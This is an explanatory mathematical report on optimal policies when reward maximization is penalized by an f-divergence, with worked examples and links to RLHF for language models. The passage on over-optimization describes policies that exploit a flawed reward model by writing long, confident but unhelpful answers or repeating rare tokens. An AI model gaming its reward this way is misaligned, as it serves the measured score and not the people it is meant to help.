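# Optimal policies when reward maximization is penalized by an f-divergence

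## The penalized reward problem and the f-divergences

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and training adjusts those probabilities to raise the average reward. Often the policy starts from a reference policy that already behaves reasonably, and the training objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from that reference. The f-divergences are a family of such penalties, one for each suitable convex function f. For every such f, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by a weight that depends on the reward. The choice of f determines how the weight depends on the reward, and therefore how strongly the policy favours high-reward actions and whether it gives some actions zero probability.

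The main application today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of fine-tuning language models with human judgments.

### Policy, reward and penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so it is a policy with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this setting is simpler than textbook reinforcement learning because the response does not lead to a new state and a single reward covers all of it. The reward r usually comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human comparisons between responses. The reference policy π_ref is usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which reward maximization starts.

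A very small case is enough to show how everything works. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 |

The reference policy has a mean reward of 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. A policy that always answers C has a mean reward of 2, the highest possible, but the reference policy gives C least often.

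The penalized objective for one prompt is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β D_f(π‖π_ref),

where the sum runs over the responses y, and π can be any set of non-negative probabilities that add up to one. The first term is the mean reward. D_f(π‖π_ref) is the f-divergence, a number that is zero when π equals π_ref and positive otherwise. The penalty strength β is a positive factor that converts divergence into units of reward: with β = 2, each unit of divergence has to bring in 2 units of mean reward to break even. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, wrote down this objective for language models with a general f. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study the same objective but write 1/η for β, so a large η there means a weak penalty.

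Real training averages J over many prompts. If the policy can set its probabilities separately for each prompt, the problem splits into one problem per prompt, and it is enough to solve it for an arbitrary prompt. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts and may not be able to reach every solution exactly, so training approximates the optimal policy.

The penalty limits the harm from errors in the learned reward, which are worst where there was little data. If the rewards in the table were exactly right, always answering C would be the best policy. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) consider the common setup in which people compare responses drawn from the reference policy. In the example, C would make up only a tenth of those responses, so its reward would be estimated from the least data. Suppose C's true reward is 0. Then the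 policy that always answers C has a measured reward of 2 and a true reward of 0, while the reference policy has a true mean reward of 0.3.

This failure is called over-optimization. The measured reward keeps rising while real quality peaks and then falls. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy against the first model and checked it with the second. At around 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. In milder cases of over-optimization, the policy learns to write long, confident answers that score well but aren't helpful. In worse cases, it repeats rare tokens that happen to raise the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, correspondingly justifies the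 penalty as a way to keep the policy near the region where the reward model was trained.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that the penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward, by restricting the maximization to a smaller set of policies, but does not correct the reward itself. The same paper points to recent large training runs for reasoning that work without any such penalty, including one whose rewards come from fixed rules. That fits the argument above, since a sound rule need not become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference. The case for a penalty is much stronger when a learned model supplies the reward.

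### What an f-divergence is

For each response, let the weight be the ratio w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y). A weight of 1 means that the policy has left the response alone, 2 means that it has doubled the probability, and 0 means that it has removed the response. The f-divergence is the average of f(w) under the reference policy:

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) f(w(y)).

Here every response has a positive reference probability, so the ratio is always defined. The function f, called the generator, must be convex and satisfy f(1) = 0. Alfréd Rényi introduced these divergences in 1961.

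Convexity matters for two reasons. First, it keeps the divergence from being negative, so subtracting it never raises the objective. The average weight under the reference policy is always 1, because multiplying each weight by its reference probability gives π, which sums to 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex f(w) is at least f of the average weight, so the divergence is at least f(1) = 0. If f is also strictly convex around 1, the divergence is zero only when the two policies are equal. The concave function f(t) = log t also satisfies f(1) = 0, but its average is negative for every policy that differs from the reference, so subtracting it would raise the objective for those policies.

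The convexity of f also ensures that any local maximum is a global one, because the mean reward is linear in the probabilities and subtracting a convex penalty leaves a concave objective. If f is strictly convex, there is exactly one optimal policy. Strict convexity also makes the derivative f′ strictly increasing, so it can be inverted, and the general solution uses that inverse.

Three generators do most of the work in what follows. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, and all logarithms are natural.

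| Divergence | Generator f(t) | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref) | t log t − t + 1 | Σ π log(π/π_ref) |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π) | −log t + t − 1 | Σ π_ref log(π_ref/π) |
| Chi-squared | ½(t − 1)² | ½ Σ π_ref (w − 1)² |

A trial policy gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Relative to the reference, it halves the probability of A, leaves that of B unchanged and quadruples that of C. The last three columns show f(w) for each generator, and the bottom row shows the average of each column, weighted by the reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

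| Response | Trial probability | Weight w | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.193 | 0.125 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 4 | 2.545 | 1.614 | 4.5 |
| Divergence | | | 0.347 | 0.277 | 0.525 |

Most of the difference between the divergences comes from C. The chi-squared penalty for a fourfold weight is 4.5, nearly three times the forward KL penalty. For A, whose probability is halved, forward KL instead gives the largest penalty and chi-squared the smallest.

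The trial policy has a mean reward of 1.1. With β = 1, its objective is therefore 0.753 under reverse KL, 0.823 under forward KL and 0.575 under chi-squared. The reference policy has no penalty and an objective of 0.5, so the trial policy improves on it under all three divergences. Always answering C is worse than the reference policy under all three. Its reverse KL of log 10, about 2.30, and its chi-squared divergence of 4.5 both exceed its reward of 2. Its forward KL is infinite because it gives A and B zero probability.

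### Scaling and names

Formulas from different papers often differ, usually only by convention. For example, adding a multiple of t − 1 to f doesn't change the divergence, because the average of w − 1 is zero. Wang et al. and Wu et al. can therefore list t log t for reverse KL and −log t for forward KL. The longer forms above have zero slope at t = 1, so no single response can contribute a negative amount.

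Multiplying f by a constant changes the divergence, so β has to change to compensate. Here f is scaled so that f(1) = 0, f′(1) = 0 and f″(1) = 1. Every smooth f-divergence is then close to half the average of (w − 1)² when the policy has moved only a little. For example, a policy that goes a tenth of the way from the reference to the trial policy has probabilities 0.57, 0.3 and 0.13. Its reverse KL, forward KL and chi-squared divergences are 0.0049, 0.0045 and 0.0053. For the full step, chi-squared was almost double forward KL. A given β therefore penalizes small changes about equally for every smooth f, and the choice of f starts to matter as the changes grow.

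Papers differ by a factor of two in how they define the chi-squared divergence. Huang and colleagues include the factor of ½, as this report does. Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues omit it, so β = 1 in their objective corresponds to β = 2 here. In their own objective, Huang and colleagues replace the divergence with the average of w under π, which equals one plus twice the halved divergence. For the trial policy, that average is 1 + 2 × 0.525 = 2.05. Huang and colleagues note that a constant scaling and shift make no difference to the method, which is true if the reader adjusts β. The factor matters more in a sum of two divergences. Huang and colleagues combine ½(t − 1)² with t log t, while Wu and colleagues combine (t − 1)² with t log t, and no choice of β turns one mixture into the other.

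The names of the two KL divergences are even less settled. Here reverse KL means KL(π‖π_ref), the usual penalty in language-model training, and forward KL means KL(π_ref‖π). Lambert uses "reverse" the same way and gives a useful intuition for the difference. Reverse KL heavily penalizes a policy for putting a lot of probability where the reference put little, while forward KL penalizes it for putting too little where the reference put a lot.

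Many works on statistics use the labels the other way round, with plain "KL" for the generator t log t and "reverse KL" for −log t. The generator alone doesn't show which divergence is meant, because swapping the two policies inside D_f also swaps the generators. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), which describes a training method whose reference policy slowly follows the policy being trained, has two tables that show this. Forward KL has the generator −log t when the trained policy is the first argument and t log t when it is the second. It is safer to check which distribution comes first and ignore the label.

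### Fitting a fixed target is a different problem

Another line of work also combines f-divergences with language models, but its results do not carry over to the penalized reward problem. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) first choose a target distribution p that represents the desired behaviour. One of their targets takes a pretrained model and removes every text that contains a curse word. Another multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the solution of the penalized problem under reverse KL. They then pick an f and train the policy π to minimize D_f(π‖p).

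In that problem every f has the same exact optimum, π = p, where the divergence is zero. The choice of f matters when the network cannot represent the target p, because each f then favours a different compromise, and also when one f makes training easier than another. Go and colleagues compared four divergences on thirteen tasks and found that none was best overall, although the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, often struck a good balance. Their comparison is good evidence about how to approximate a chosen target, but it doesn't help much in choosing which penalty to subtract from a reward.

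In the penalized problem, f changes the optimum itself, even for a policy with complete freedom. The running example shows this before any solution formula. Compare the trial policy with a more cautious one that gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, again with β = 1:

| Policy | Mean reward | J, reverse KL | J, forward KL | J, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 1.10 | 0.753 | 0.823 | 0.575 |
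| Cautious (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.85 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.700 |

Both KL penalties rank the trial policy above the cautious one, while chi-squared reverses the order. If the trial policy had been a fixed target, no f could have ranked the cautious policy above it.

*EMA Policy Gradient* covers both problems. One appendix derives the optimal policies for a general f-divergence penalty, and another fixes the reverse-KL solution as the target and varies the f that measures the distance to it. The problems differ in the second argument of the divergence, which is the reference policy in the penalized problem and the target in the fitting problem. The penalized problem includes the reward as a separate term, while the target in the fitting problem already incorporates the preferences.

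## The general solution for any f

For each prompt, the optimal policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · h((r(y) − λ)/β).

The weight function h is the inverse of the derivative f′, set to zero where clipping applies. The shift λ is a single number for each prompt, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Wang et al. and Wu et al. both give versions of this formula for language models. The formula holds whenever f is strictly convex and differentiable for t > 0. Total variation has neither property, so it needs a separate proof.

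### Deriving the formula

The probabilities must sum to one, and none of them may be negative. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds a term to the objective for each of these constraints. With a multiplier λ for the sum and a multiplier μ(y) ≥ 0 for each response, the Lagrangian is

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − λ (Σ_y π(y) − 1) + Σ_y μ(y) π(y).

At the optimum, its derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero. The derivative of π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is simply f′(w(y)), because the chain rule produces a factor 1/π_ref(y) that cancels the factor in front. This gives the stationarity condition

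f′(w(y)) = (r(y) − λ)/β + μ(y)/β.

The last condition is complementary slackness, μ(y) π(y) = 0, so the multiplier μ(y) can be positive only if the response y has zero probability. Together with the original constraints, these conditions are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions.

If the policy gives y a positive probability, then μ(y) = 0 and f′(w) = (r − λ)/β. Because f′ is strictly increasing, exactly one weight satisfies this equation. If the policy gives y zero probability, then f′(0) equals (r − λ)/β plus a non-negative term, so (r − λ)/β is at most f′(0). Let h(s) be (f′)⁻¹(s) when s is above f′(0), and zero otherwise. The weight is then h((r − λ)/β) in both cases.

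In the stationarity condition, βf′(w) is the marginal penalty, the extra penalty per unit of probability added to a response. Reward minus marginal penalty must equal λ for every response the policy uses. If this difference were larger for one response than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective.

For the chi-squared divergence, f′(t) = t − 1, so h(s) = max(0, 1 + s). In the three-response example with β = 1, the weights are 1 + r − λ. Their average under the reference policy is 1.5 − λ, which must equal 1, so λ = 0.5. The weights are then 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25.

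With a weaker penalty, β = 0.4, the same calculation would give A a weight of −0.25. The optimal policy sets this weight to zero, so the probabilities of B and C must sum to one. That raises λ from 0.5 to 0.65 and gives B and C the probabilities 0.5625 and 0.4375. The stationarity condition for A becomes −1 = (0 − 0.65 + μ)/0.4, so μ = 0.25. A's reward would have to rise by this amount before the policy began to use A.

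### Why the optimum is unique

The KKT conditions are enough to identify the maximum here because the objective is concave, but a direct proof is short and also useful later. Write s(y) = (r(y) − λ)/β. Since the probabilities of any policy sum to one,

J(π) = λ + β Σ_y π_ref(y) [s(y) w(y) − f(w(y))].

Each bracket depends on the weight of only one response. Its slope in w is s − f′(w), which falls as w rises. The bracket therefore peaks at w = h(s), which is the solution of f′(w) = s, or 0 if the slope at w = 0 is zero or negative. The policy with these weights maximizes every bracket, so no other policy has a higher objective.

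Strict convexity also means that two different policies can't both be optimal. If they were, the policy halfway between them would have the average of their mean rewards, but a divergence strictly below the average of their divergences. Its objective would then be higher than theirs, which is a contradiction.

### How the policy responds to rewards

Because h is increasing, a response with a higher reward never gets a lower weight, and it gets a higher one unless both weights are zero. It can still be less probable, however. In the chi-squared solution, C has the highest reward and the highest weight, but B remains more probable because the reference policy gave B three times the probability it gave C.

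Under the scaling f′(1) = 0, we have h(0) = 1, so a response whose reward equals λ keeps its reference probability. Responses with higher rewards gain probability, and those with lower rewards lose it.

Adding a constant c to all rewards for a prompt raises λ by c and leaves the policy unchanged. Every difference r − λ stays the same, so the probabilities still sum to one. Human comparisons determine only differences between rewards. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that adding any prompt-dependent constant to the reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged. If the optimal policy depended on such a constant, the comparisons would not determine the policy.

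Raising one response's reward affects all responses through λ. Differentiating the condition that the probabilities sum to one shows that λ rises by a weighted average of the changes in reward, where each response with positive probability counts in proportion to π_ref(y)/f″(w(y)). For chi-squared without clipping, f″ = 1, so the proportions are the reference probabilities. With β = 1, raising C's reward by 0.1 raises λ by 0.01, so C's weight rises from 2.5 to 2.59 and the weights of A and B each fall by 0.01.

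The same proportions appear in the gradients of policies with this form. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study how fast policy-gradient training converges. Under reverse KL, the proportions equal the policy's own probabilities, so a response that has become very rare has almost no influence on the gradient, which can make training very slow.

### The same formula from the convex conjugate

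The convex conjugate of f is f*(s), the largest value of s·t − f(t) over all t ≥ 0. The brackets in the proof above have exactly this form, so the highest value of each bracket is f*(s). The weight that achieves it is the derivative of f* at s, because changing s slightly changes the maximum at a rate equal to the maximizing t. Hence h = (f*)′, and

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (f*)′((r(y) − λ)/β).

Writing the weight as the derivative of f* handles clipping automatically. For chi-squared, f*(s) = s + s²/2 when s ≥ −1 and f*(s) = −1/2 when s < −1, so the weight is 1 + s when s ≥ −1 and zero otherwise.

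Published conjugates do not always include the flat part. For the chi-squared generator (t − 1)², *f-GRPO and Beyond*, a 2026 paper on divergence-based training methods, lists s²/4 + s for every real s. That is the conjugate if t may also be negative. Its derivative, 1 + s/2, is negative for s below −2, so a reader who uses the derivative to compute a policy has to set negative values to zero.

The conjugate also gives an upper bound. For any number λ, correct or not, every policy satisfies

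J(π) ≤ λ + β Σ_y π_ref(y) f*((r(y) − λ)/β).

The correct λ minimizes the bound, and the minimum equals the optimal objective. For chi-squared with β = 1, the bound is 0.85 at both λ = 0 and λ = 1, and it reaches its minimum of 0.725 at λ = 0.5. The optimal policy therefore has an objective of 0.725. Computing the bound also lets one check how far a given policy falls short of the optimum, even when the optimum is unknown.

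### The slope of f at its two ends

Since f′ is increasing, f′(t) has a limit ℓ as t goes to zero and a limit u as t goes to infinity, either of which may be infinite. Latham and Moharrami state the general solution in terms of ℓ and u. They study RLHF with a second reward, such as the welfare of a protected group, whose average must reach a minimum. For a fixed multiplier on that requirement, the problem reduces to the usual one, with a weighted sum of the two rewards as the reward.

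Their result assumes finitely many responses, each with positive reference probability. The generator must be strictly convex, continuously differentiable for t > 0 and lower semicontinuous, which here means that it doesn't jump upwards at t = 0. Under these conditions

- h(s) = 0 when ℓ is finite and s ≤ ℓ, and h(s) is the inverse of f′ when ℓ < s < u;
- the optimal policy is unique, and exactly one λ makes its probabilities sum to one;
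- if u is finite, λ > r_max − βu, where r_max is the highest reward.

Wang et al. and Wu et al. instead assume that f′ is undefined at zero. This makes every multiplier μ(y) zero and gives a simpler formula, but it excludes chi-squared and all cases of clipping.

| Divergence | Slope at zero, ℓ | Slope at infinity, u | Can clip? | Lower bound on λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −∞ | ∞ | no | none |
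| Chi-squared | −1 | ∞ | yes | none |
| Forward KL | −∞ | 1 | no | r_max − β |
| Jensen–Shannon | −∞ | 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386 | no | r_max − 1.386β |

The Jensen–Shannon generator in the table is twice the usual one, so that f″(1) = 1. *f-GRPO and Beyond* uses the usual one and gives its slope at infinity as log 2. For −log t, which the paper labels reverse KL, it gives a slope of zero, because that generator lacks the t − 1 term in the table's version. Adding a multiple of t − 1 to a generator changes both slopes and λ but leaves the policy the same.

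The slope of f at zero, ℓ, determines whether the optimal policy can drop a response completely. If ℓ is finite, the marginal penalty stays finite as a response's probability falls to zero, so the policy can drop a response whose reward is low enough. If ℓ is −∞, giving a missing response a small enough probability lowers the penalty by more than it can lower the expected reward, so every response keeps some probability, though it may be tiny. In the example with β = 0.4, A gets zero probability under chi-squared and 3.1% under reverse KL.

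The divergence can be finite even when the slope of f at zero is infinite. For example, the policy that always answers C has a reverse KL of 2.30, but it is not optimal for any β > 0.

Clipping makes training harder. Labbi and colleagues note that generators with a finite slope at zero produce sparse policies that do not vary smoothly with their parameters. The assumptions of their convergence proofs exclude these generators.

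The slope at infinity, u, determines how heavily the divergence penalizes concentrating probability on a rare response. If u is finite, f(w) is at most u(w − 1) for weights above 1. A response given probability p therefore adds at most βup to the penalty, no matter how rarely the reference policy produces it. If u is infinite, the penalty per unit of probability grows without limit as the reference probability shrinks.

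If there are infinitely many responses and their rewards have no upper limit, no optimal policy exists when u is finite. Moving half of the probability to a response with a high enough reward can make the mean reward arbitrarily large, while the penalty stays below a fixed amount. The condition λ > r_max − βu also fails, because r_max is infinite and λ must be finite. An infinite u is necessary but not always sufficient. With reverse KL, for example, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy must also be finite.

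A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so an optimal policy always exists. A bounded penalty can still lead to extreme policies, as in the Jensen–Shannon case below.

### Computing λ

For a given λ, let S(λ) be the total probability that the formula assigns:

S(λ) = Σ_y π_ref(y) h((r(y) − λ)/β).

Raising λ lowers every positive weight, so S decreases continuously, and strictly as long as any weight is positive. S tends to zero as λ increases and grows without limit as λ decreases to the lower bound, or to −∞ if there is none. Exactly one λ therefore gives S(λ) = 1.

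Bisection finds λ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. If the probabilities sum to more than 1 at the midpoint, the midpoint is too small and the search continues in the upper half. If they sum to less than 1, it continues in the lower half.

The search for λ can start with the interval from r_max − βf′(1/π_ref(y_best)) to r_max, where y_best is a response with the highest reward. At the upper endpoint, no weight exceeds h(0) = 1, so the total is at most 1. At the lower endpoint, y_best alone has probability 1, so the total is at least 1. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025), which uses the same formula to train identity-verification systems, gives these endpoints for β = 1. It credits the method to *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences* (Roulet, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which generalizes the usual training loss of classifiers by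 replacing KL with other f-divergences. If u is finite, the lower endpoint is above the bound on λ, so the search never evaluates h where it is undefined.

For chi-squared with β = 1, the starting interval runs from 2 − (10 − 1) = −7 to 2. The first five steps are:

| λ tried | Total probability S(λ) | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 4.000 | −2.5 to 2 |
| −0.25 | 1.750 | −0.25 to 2 |
| 0.875 | 0.625 | −0.25 to 0.875 |
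| 0.3125 | 1.188 | 0.3125 to 0.875 |
| 0.59375 | 0.906 | 0.3125 to 0.59375 |

After 20 steps the interval is less than 0.00001 wide and still contains the exact answer, 0.5. The same procedure works for any f that meets the conditions above, though chi-squared doesn't need bisection when nothing is clipped.

For a language model, computing S is the harder part because the sum runs over all possible responses. Latham and Moharrami note that such exact calculations can be practical for a finite list of candidate responses, but are a strong assumption for unrestricted text. One can instead estimate S by drawing responses from the reference policy and averaging h((r − λ)/β) over them. The estimate is poor if rare responses with very large weights make up much of the total. Some training methods avoid computing λ by comparing two responses to the same prompt, so that λ cancels.

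### A shift inside h, not a divisor outside it

A tempting shortcut is to compute h(r/β) for every response and divide by the total:

π(y) = π_ref(y) h(r(y)/β) / Z.

The probabilities sum to one, but the policy is generally not optimal. In the September 2023 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues present this policy as the solution, then rewrite it with λ inside h as if the two forms were equivalent. The error does not affect their theorem or training loss, which rely on the version with λ inside h.

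For chi-squared with β = 1, h(r/β) takes the values 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, which sum to 1.5.

| Form | A | B | C | Mean reward | Divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor outside h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| Shift inside h | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.225 | 0.725 |

The loss in this example is small, but the divisor form has a more serious problem, which is that adding the same constant to every reward changes its policy. Adding 1 to all three rewards changes the probabilities to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, even though the comparisons used to learn a reward cannot determine this constant.

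The divisor form also depends on the choice among equivalent generators. The generators ½(t − 1)² and ½(t² − 1) define the same divergence because they differ by t − 1. With the second generator, h(s) = s for positive s, and the divisor form gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. That policy has an objective value of 0.5, no better than the reference policy. With λ inside h, both generators give 0.3, 0.45 and 0.25.

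The two forms agree for reverse KL, where h is an exponential and exp((r − λ)/β) = exp(r/β)/exp(λ/β). This is probably why the divisor form looks natural to people who know the reverse KL solution.

### Jensen–Shannon: a weight with a pole

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of the two policies with their average. In the scaling used here, its generator is

f(t) = 2t log t − 2(t + 1) log((t + 1)/2),

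with derivative f′(t) = 2 log(2t/(1 + t)). Setting this equal to s and solving for t gives the weight

h(s) = 1/(2 exp(−s/2) − 1).

The weight has a pole at s = 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386, where the denominator reaches zero, and it goes to infinity as s approaches this value from below. Above the pole, the expression is negative, so it cannot be a weight. The weight grows abruptly near the pole. At s = 1, 1.3 and 1.38, the Jensen–Shannon weights are about 4.7, 22.7 and 317, while the reverse KL weights are 2.7, 3.7 and 4.0.

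For the usual generator, which is half of the one above, the exponent is −s instead of −s/2. The formula Labbi and colleagues list for the usual generator has an extra factor of 2 in the exponent, and would be correct for half the usual generator.

In the running example with β = 1, λ must be above 2 − 1.386 = 0.614. Bisection gives λ ≈ 1.017 and a policy with probabilities 0.258, 0.295 and 0.447. B's reward of 1 is just below λ, so B loses a little probability. All three weights are moderate, and the pole causes no problems.

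Suppose instead that the reference policy produces C with probability one in a million, and A and B with probabilities of about two thirds and one third. The rewards are still 0, 1 and 2. Because λ must stay above 0.614, A's weight can be at most 0.582 and B's at most 1.541. Together they account for at most 90.2% of the probability, so the remaining 9.8% has to go to C, which gives it a weight of about 98,000. Under reverse KL, C would get 0.0005% of the probability.

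The Jensen–Shannon policy gives C in about one answer in ten, whereas the reference policy almost never gives it. This is an improvement if C's reward is correct, but the reward for such a rare response is particularly at risk of being wrong, in which case about a tenth of the policy's answers repeat the error.

### Total variation: a kink instead of a curve

The total variation distance, ½ Σ |π(y) − π_ref(y)|, is the total probability that the policy moves from some responses to others. Its generator f(t) = ½|t − 1| has slope −½ below t = 1 and ½ above it, so f′ has no inverse and the general formula does not apply. Wang and colleagues leave this divergence for future work, but the optimal policy is easy to find directly.

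Let m(y) be the amount of probability that a policy takes away from response y. The penalty is β times the sum of these amounts. The mean reward rises most if all of the removed probability goes to the response with the highest reward. Therefore

J(π) − J(π_ref) ≤ Σ_y m(y) [r_max − r(y) − β],

with equality when everything goes to the best response. To make the right-hand side as large as possible, a policy should take all the probability from every response with r_max − r(y) > β and none from those with a smaller gap. Responses within β of the best reward keep their reference probability, and the best response receives all the rest.

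| Penalty strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β above 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| β between 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| β below 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With β = 1.5, for example, the policy with probabilities 0, 0.3 and 0.7 has a mean reward of 1.7, a penalty of 0.9 and an objective of 0.8. As β falls, the policy stays constant and then jumps.

At β = 1 the optimum is not unique. B's reward is exactly β below C's, so moving probability from B to C raises the expected reward and the penalty by the same amount. The policies (0, 0.3, 0.7) and (0, 0, 1) both have an objective of 1.1, as does every policy between them. There would also be many optimal policies if two responses tied for the highest reward. For other divergences, strict convexity makes the optimal policy unique.

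The bracket argument still explains the result if λ = r_max − β/2. Then s is ½ for the best response, and s·w − f(w) has the same value for every weight from 1 upwards, so that response can receive whatever probability the others lose. For responses with s between −½ and ½, the expression peaks at the kink, w = 1, and for those with s below −½, it peaks at w = 0. These thresholds do not depend on the reference probabilities, so the best response receives all the moved probability even if the reference policy almost never produces it.

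### The same solution in other problems

In reinforcement learning with several steps, an action also affects later rewards. Labbi and colleagues show that the formula then holds separately in each state, with the reward replaced by the optimal action value. This value is the immediate reward plus discounted future rewards, minus future penalties. Adding the same constant to every action value in a state does not change the policy there.

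A parallel result in statistics concerns choosing a model from training data. In *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization*, Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026) look for the probability distribution P over models that minimizes the average of the empirical risk L (a model's mean error on the training data) plus an f-divergence penalty for departing from a reference distribution Q. This is the policy problem with r = −L. With β as the penalty strength and λ as the shift, as before, the optimal weight of a model is h((−L − λ)/β). The paper uses λ for the penalty strength and β for the shift.

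Daunas and colleagues also prove that the penalized problem and a constrained problem have the same solution. In terms of policies, the optimal policy for a given β has the highest mean reward among all policies whose divergence is no greater than its own. This is because a policy with a higher mean reward and no more divergence would have a higher penalized objective.

Their setting allows a continuous set of models, where a solution is harder to guarantee. If the divergence has a finite slope at infinity, λ cannot fall below its bound, and the total probability at the bound may still be less than one. In the Jensen–Shannon example, the remaining 9.8% could go to C, but in a continuous set there may be no single model with positive reference probability. For such divergences, the theorem may apply only when the penalty is strong enough. If it applies at one penalty strength, it applies at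 every larger one.

Their theorem also requires every weight to be positive, so it doesn't cover clipped chi-squared. They describe the existence of solutions outside their assumptions as an open problem. The bracket argument resolves this for chi-squared, since it doesn't need positive weights and a suitable λ always exists because the risk is never negative. Their explicit formula for the chi-squared weight also has an error. In the notation here, the formula is (β + L_Q − L)/(2β) for the generator t² − 1, where L_Q is the average risk under Q. Its average under Q is one half, so it doesn't define a probability distribution. Replacing the β in the numerator with 2β corrects it.

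## Reverse KL and exponential weights

The reverse KL generator, t log t − t + 1, has the derivative log t, and the inverse of the logarithm is the exponential. The general rule therefore gives each response the weight

w(y) = exp((r(y) − λ)/β).

The factor exp(−λ/β) is the same for every response, so it comes out of the sum of the probabilities. What remains is

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. The probabilities sum to one when exp(−λ/β) Z = 1, so λ = β log Z and

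π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In the running example with β = 1, Z = 0.6 + 0.3e + 0.1e² ≈ 2.154 and λ ≈ 0.768.

| Response | Reference probability | exp(r) | Weight | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.464 | 0.279 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.718 | 1.262 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.1 | 7.389 | 3.430 | 0.343 |

The mean reward rises from 0.5 to about 1.064, at a divergence of 0.297.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and Z as the normalizing constant. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues for interpreting language model fine-tuning this way.

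### The optimal value is β log Z

Rearranging the weight formula gives r(y) − β log w(y) = λ for every response. The average of the left-hand side under the optimal policy is its mean reward minus its penalty, so the optimal objective is λ itself:

J(π*) = β log Z.

In the example this is 0.768, slightly above the trial policy's 0.753. For other divergences, λ generally differs from the optimal objective. Under chi-squared, λ was 0.5 and the optimal objective was 0.725.

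Any other policy falls short of the optimum by a simple amount. Substituting r = β log Z + β log(π*/π_ref) into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Lambert derives the optimal policy from this identity, since the last KL is zero only when π = π*. The trial policy's KL from the optimal policy is 0.014, which equals its shortfall at β = 1.

Maximizing the objective is therefore the same as fitting the fixed target π* under reverse KL. A flexible policy can match the whole target, although reverse KL is commonly believed to make a policy "mode-seeking", meaning that it concentrates on one kind of good response and misses the rest. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) points out that this happens when the policy is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to fit two peaks. If a flexible policy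 still loses diversity, the target itself probably has little. The target's diversity depends on β, the rewards and the reference policy.

| β | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from reference | β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.439 | 0.362 | 0.199 | 0.760 | 0.068 | 0.624 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 1.064 | 0.297 | 0.768 |
| 0.4 | 0.031 | 0.191 | 0.777 | 1.746 | 1.415 | 1.180 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.000 | 2.301 | 1.770 |

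As β grows, β log Z approaches the mean reward of the reference policy, 0.5. As β shrinks, it approaches the highest reward, 2.

### Only reverse KL has a divisor

Apart from rescaled versions of the reverse KL generator, no other strictly convex, differentiable generator lets a divisor replace the shift λ.

To prove it, suppose that for some f there is a function g such that the optimal policy is always π_ref(y) g(r(y)/β)/Z, whatever the rewards and the reference probabilities. When all rewards are equal, the optimal policy is the reference policy, so g can't be zero anywhere. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and with it the ratio of any two weights. For two responses with scaled rewards s and 0, and a scaled constant c, this means

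g(s + c)/g(c) = g(s)/g(0).

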